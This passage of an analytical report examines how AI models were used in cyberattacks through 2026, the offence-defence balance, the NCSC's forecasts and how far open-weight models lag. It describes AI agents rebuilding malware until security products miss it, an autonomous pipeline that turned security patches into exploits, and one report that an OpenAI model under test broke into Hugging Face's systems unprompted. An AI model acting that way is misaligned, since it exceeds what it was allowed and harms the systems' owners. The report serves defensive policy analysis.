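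The same group used AI agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until those products no longer detected it. This is relevant to evasion, a weak point for GPT-6 Astra in Irregular's tests, but getting past a malware scanner is a much narrower skill than staying hidden from a competent security team.

Other cases involved more speed than stealth. An affiliate of the data-theft group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The affiliate also stole more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, covering more than 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates set up automated research on network appliances, and one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

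The attackers in these cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious cyber operations that used its stronger Mythos-class models, which have extra safeguards. So even Anthropic's most striking cases from 2026 show what attackers could do with models below the frontier.

*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a system that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. The system compared popular web software before and after each security update, drafted exploits for the flaws it identified, and ran them with no human involved. The server also held data from victims. Only two months earlier, Google had said it had not seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

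This is a clear change in what attackers had deployed, but it does not yet show how well the system worked. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, notes that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, and that some AI-generated exploits failed.

A model can also break into real systems when no attacker is directing it. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, an OpenAI model under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

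### What attackers ordinarily use AI for

Anthropic warns that its September cases "aren't typical misuse", since it picked the most notable and novel ones. A broader sample, though still limited to people Anthropic caught, is the 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that the most common use of AI, found in 67.3% of these accounts, was making offensive tools such as malware. Writing malware is usually a much shorter job than a whole intrusion, so this looks more like help with one stage of an attack than like the autonomous campaigns above.

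Google's regular threat reports track changes in attackers' use of AI over a year. In November 2025, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that attackers had moved beyond productivity gains to using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Yet the February 2026 edition again emphasised productivity gains, in reconnaissance, malware development and tricking people into giving up access. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale application" of AI models. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* also announced the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI, though Google may have stopped it before the attacker could use it widely. Exploit_agent followed in November.

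OpenAI gave a more restrained account in October 2025, saying that attackers were using AI to speed up their existing methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Anthropic's account changed more over time. In mid-2025 it described criminals who used Claude but stayed closely involved in directing the attack. In most of the operations in its September 2026 report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack directly, while people chose the targets and reviewed what they had stolen.

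Such descriptions point in the same direction as the capability tests, but it is hard to derive a growth rate from them. Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities is more useful. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*, reports that attackers exploited 141 distinct vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was therefore about two-thirds higher in 2026. By comparison, a time horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows more than fourfold in ten months, the time between the midpoints of the two periods.

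The comparison is crude, because nobody has shown that the number of exploited flaws should rise in proportion to the time horizon, and a single flaw can affect one victim or thousands. Still, these figures offer little evidence that real attacks are multiplying as fast as the test results.

### Why attacks may lag behind capability

One explanation is that most attackers don't need the models' most advanced skills. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals want easy money and won't do extra work unless they have to. Real attacks are often simpler than CTF challenges, and attackers still get in through flaws that are years old. On this view, criminals will use AI for phishing messages, cloned websites and routine parts of an intrusion long before they use it to find zero-days.

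If Sanabria is right, exploitation should grow mainly through known flaws, which is what Google found. Greig reports that Google attributed the 2026 increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's Threat Intelligence Group, told Matthews that attackers were mostly targeting known, unfixed problems with greater speed and scale. Exploit_agent also targeted known flaws, working from published fixes.

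The argument applies less to well-resourced groups. Spies with specific, well-defended targets can't move on to an easier victim. The Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic investigated researched zero-days continuously, and in May SiliconANGLE (2026) described a North Korean group that had sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse vulnerabilities and check exploits.

Cost could also delay adoption. Sanabria noted that an index of AI attack capability from the consultancy Booz Allen left out what the attacks cost. Even a five-figure sum might put attackers off. But the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost only $168, so getting access to a comparable model without safeguards is probably a bigger obstacle for criminals than the price.

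This kind of lag could end abruptly. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the entire job, so a slow rise in attacks now is weak evidence that attacks will keep rising slowly.

Attacks may also have already grown faster than the public record suggests. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and no AI company can monitor models that attackers run on their own machines. Exploit_agent used several models, some locally hosted, and Google learned of it from a server that its operator had left exposed. According to Riley, autonomous tools currently leave noisy traces that make them easier to detect. The known cases may therefore overrepresent careless operators and miss the most capable ones.

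Selective reporting makes the size of the gap harder to estimate. Threat reports favour new and dramatic cases, which makes advanced AI use look more common than it is, while companies may not disclose intrusions that would embarrass them or their customers. Better detection can also raise the number of known cases. If investigators went from noticing one in ten AI-run intrusions to noticing one in five, known cases would double even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

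## Does growing AI capability favour attackers or defenders?

A model that can complete longer hacking tasks is useful to both sides. An intruder can use it to find a flaw in software, and the company that wrote the software can use it to find and fix the same flaw. A longer time horizon therefore doesn't by itself determine whether attackers or defenders benefit more (the offence–defence balance). That also depends on who gets strong models first, how quickly defenders repair flaws, and whether they notice intruders in time.

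### What happens when both sides search harder

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) argued that in some kinds of conflict, increased effort by both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later. One of their examples was the search for software flaws. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so attackers can use most of what they find. When both search thoroughly, defenders have already fixed nearly everything that attackers discover.

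A simple calculation shows the pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability x, and defenders fix whatever they find at once. The expected number of flaws that attackers can use is

100 · x · (1 − x)

This gives nine flaws when x is 10%, 25 at 50%, nine at 90%, and about one at 99%. If defenders have a better model and find 90% of the flaws while attackers find 50%, attackers can expect five usable flaws. If the two sides swap models, attackers can expect 45.

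Even one usable flaw may be enough for an attack, so defenders gain the advantage late. Attackers still have about a 63% chance of holding at least one usable flaw at 99%, and a little under 10% at 99.9%. But two sides that use similar models will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves attackers with fewer usable flaws than calculated here.

Andrew Lohn's 2025 report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, covers how AI changes the systems people depend on, intrusion tactics and attackers' incentives, as well as the search for flaws. These changes can help attackers or defenders. For example, a company that gives an AI assistant access to its email creates a new target, even if the same technology helps its security team.

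### The attackers' advantage in speed

The best argument that growing AI capability favours attackers is that they can act as soon as they have a working exploit, while the software's maintainers have to write and test a fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. The fix can also point attackers to the flaw, as it did with exploit_agent.

Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 machines. Once a fix is available, their owners patch half of the remaining machines every ten days. After t days, the number still exposed is

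10,000 · 2^(−t / 10)

An exploit that is ready on day 20 meets 2,500 exposed machines. One that is ready on day 2 meets about 8,700.

If the owners instead patch half of the remaining machines every two days, 5,000 machines are still unpatched when the day-2 exploit is ready. That is twice as many as the day-20 exploit could reach under slow patching, but they are exposed for less time. Counting the days each machine stays exposed after the exploit is ready, the day-2 exploit has a total of about 14,000 machine-days with fast patching and about 126,000 with slow patching. The day-20 exploit had about 36,000 with slow patching. Faster patching therefore helps a lot if attackers work through their targets gradually, and less if they hit every exposed machine within hours.

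It doesn't help with machines that nobody can patch. If 500 of the 10,000 run software whose maker no longer issues fixes, all 500 will still be exposed a year later.

Exploits seem to be arriving much faster. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), by the policy research group IAPS, cites data from the tracking site Zero Day Clock. The average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025, and to 20 hours by April 2026. In the example above, if an exploit arrived after 20 hours, more than 9,400 machines would still be unpatched under slow patching. To reduce that number to 2,500, the owners would have to patch half of the remaining machines every ten hours.

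The 20-hour figure comes from a dataset of 3,529 pairs of flaws and exploits, which leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. If the figure covers only flaws disclosed in 2026, it is also biased downwards, because slow exploits for those flaws hadn't had time to appear by April. IAPS thinks AI is probably contributing to the fall, but the averages can't show how much.

Patching is far slower in some industrial systems. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 operators, in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and a similar share worried about downtime. An operator that patches every 90 days has only about a 1% chance of installing a given fix within 20 hours. Industrial systems are hard to patch, though, and the survey is a poor guide to ordinary office computers, many of which update themselves.

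AI could speed up patching too, but defenders can't always use it freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports this argument from Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Chismon started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker whose AI agent crashes a server loses little, whereas a hospital whose agent does the same may have to cancel operations. The argument is strong for the next few years, but it depends on how much organisations trust their tools, which could change.

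### What defenders have that attackers lack

Defenders also have advantages, starting with access to source code. A software company can give a model its complete code, tests and design documents, while an outsider may have only the finished program. This advantage is much smaller for open-source software, which anyone can read and which many commercial products contain. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the NCSC expects extensive use of AI to find flaws in open-source software for this reason.

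Developers can also let defenders use a strong model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. IAPS objected that the project seemed to leave out major makers of industrial equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, and that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, a price volunteer maintainers were unlikely to pay. Anthropic's free scanner for open-source projects later addressed part of this objection. However, early access helps only if recipients can fix the vulnerabilities they find.

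The evidence on patching is fairly encouraging for defenders. AI can draft and test fixes, not just find flaws, and the pace of repair has risen sharply. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

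However, a patch protects only the people who install it. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) told organisations to expect a surge of patches addressing decades of neglected problems. Each patch gives administrators more work and helps attackers work out the flaw that remains on machines without it. A surge can therefore make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe for a while, even as the software improves.

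In the long run, defenders can hope to exhaust the stock of old flaws. A flaw that everyone has patched is gone for good, and companies can use the same models to check new code before release. But developers keep adding code, and stronger models will find flaws that today's models miss, so the number of remaining flaws may not fall to zero. Checking code before release seems especially valuable because users don't have to install a patch to benefit.

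Even after an attacker finds a flaw and gets in, a single alarm can be enough for defenders to end a long intrusion. If each of 32 steps has an independent 5% chance of alerting the defenders, an intruder has only about a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which describes joint work with the NCSC, accordingly lists threat detection and automated response alongside hardening. Alarms help little if nobody acts on them, though, and an AI intruder may finish before a human analyst checks the alert.

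The balance will therefore probably differ between targets. A browser with automatic updates and a well-funded security team could become safer as models improve. A water company with old controllers and no night staff will probably become less safe, at least until it replaces its equipment.

### The NCSC's changing forecasts

The NCSC has published a series of forecasts that can be checked against events. It uses the British government's standard terms for likelihood, in which "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, a "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35% and a "remote chance" 5% or less.

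In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It considered sophisticated uses highly likely to remain limited to groups with good training data, expertise and resources, and more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. It expected AI to give novices a significant boost in phishing and similar deception. For lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network), it expected minimal help for skilled groups and none for novices.

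The NCSC's forecast was right about the general direction, and the best-known AI-run intrusions came after 2024. But it underestimated how much AI would help with lateral movement. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, Claude explored victims' internal systems with little supervision. The group also used an ordinary commercial model, so it didn't need its own training data. The NCSC had assumed no major AI breakthrough and had allowed a realistic possibility that resources such as training data would matter less over time.

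In May 2025, the NCSC made firmer predictions in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It said the time between a vulnerability's disclosure and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. It also said there would almost certainly be a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace with AI-enabled threats and a large number that didn't, because there was only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for defence by 2027. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lagged.

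The prediction about exploitation speed has been largely accurate, even allowing for the problems with the 20-hour figure. The NCSC also thought that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to emerge by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved, though it warned that "technical surprise is likely". Models have since completed whole attacks on AISI's ranges without help, including on the hardened Zero Energy network. This doesn't refute the forecast, since attackers may not have done the same against well-defended organisations, and an event with a 25–35% chance happens fairly often. But the need for skilled people looks much weaker than it did.

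The NCSC's evidence about real attacks began to change in autumn 2026. In early November, according to Martin, officials still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI for intrusions they would otherwise have carried out by hand. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses were new, which fits its 2024 and 2025 forecasts that AI would mostly improve existing methods.

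The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of the NCSC's basic security standards. The NCSC thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and warned against concluding that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

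"Possible – perhaps likely" is looser than the wording of the formal assessments, and "a proportion" could mean a few networks or most of them, so it will be hard to judge later whether the claim was right. The NCSC's practical advice was more definite. It told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, take unnecessary systems off the internet and patch the rest within hours instead of days. In the example of 10,000 machines, patching within hours is roughly the speed needed to keep up with a 20-hour exploit.

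### How long before anyone can download the same capability?

The NCSC also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to reach comparable capability during 2027. Until then, developers of closed models can monitor their users, block dangerous requests and ban accounts. Nobody can do this reliably once a model's weights are public, so the lag between closed and open models is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

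AISI estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on standalone tasks as the best closed models of February. Its performance on AISI's cyber ranges was closer to that of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives this longer lag less weight because it has fewer ranges than standalone tasks.

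Barry reached a similar figure in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. At AISI's 4.7-month doubling time, an open model that lags by 4 to 7 months would have between about a third and just over half of the best closed model's time horizon. The gap can be larger after a sudden jump at the frontier. AISI's comparison matched open models with closed ones from before April 2026, and it did not show how soon open models would catch up with Mythos Preview.

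A partial answer came later that month, when UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports results on The Last Ones, a 32-step range, and on exploits for the 41 flaws in ExploitBench.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
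|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the range | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Exploits that could run the attacker's own code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. One success is weak evidence of a three-month lag, especially since the best closed models were by then completing it in six or seven of ten attempts. The exploit results suggest a longer lag in developing sophisticated exploits. A longer lag will reassure organisations that mainly worry about zero-days, but it does little to protect those with old, unpatched machines, which attackers can compromise using known flaws.

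The practical lag may also be shorter than comparisons of raw capability suggest. The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model that refuses. The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token range run cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. However, DeepSeek's model got less far through the attack than GLM-5.2.

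GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026. If the 4-to-7-month lag holds, an open-weight model should match it between March and June 2027. Attackers may not have to wait that long. According to Martin, the NCSC has found them buying access to AI models from illegal resellers, as well as using cheap open models.

Developers can try to lengthen the lag. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the offensive capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an model it announced in October and planned to release with open weights. This could give defenders more time, but users may be able to restore some of the lost capability with further training, and a competitor can release a model without similar limits.
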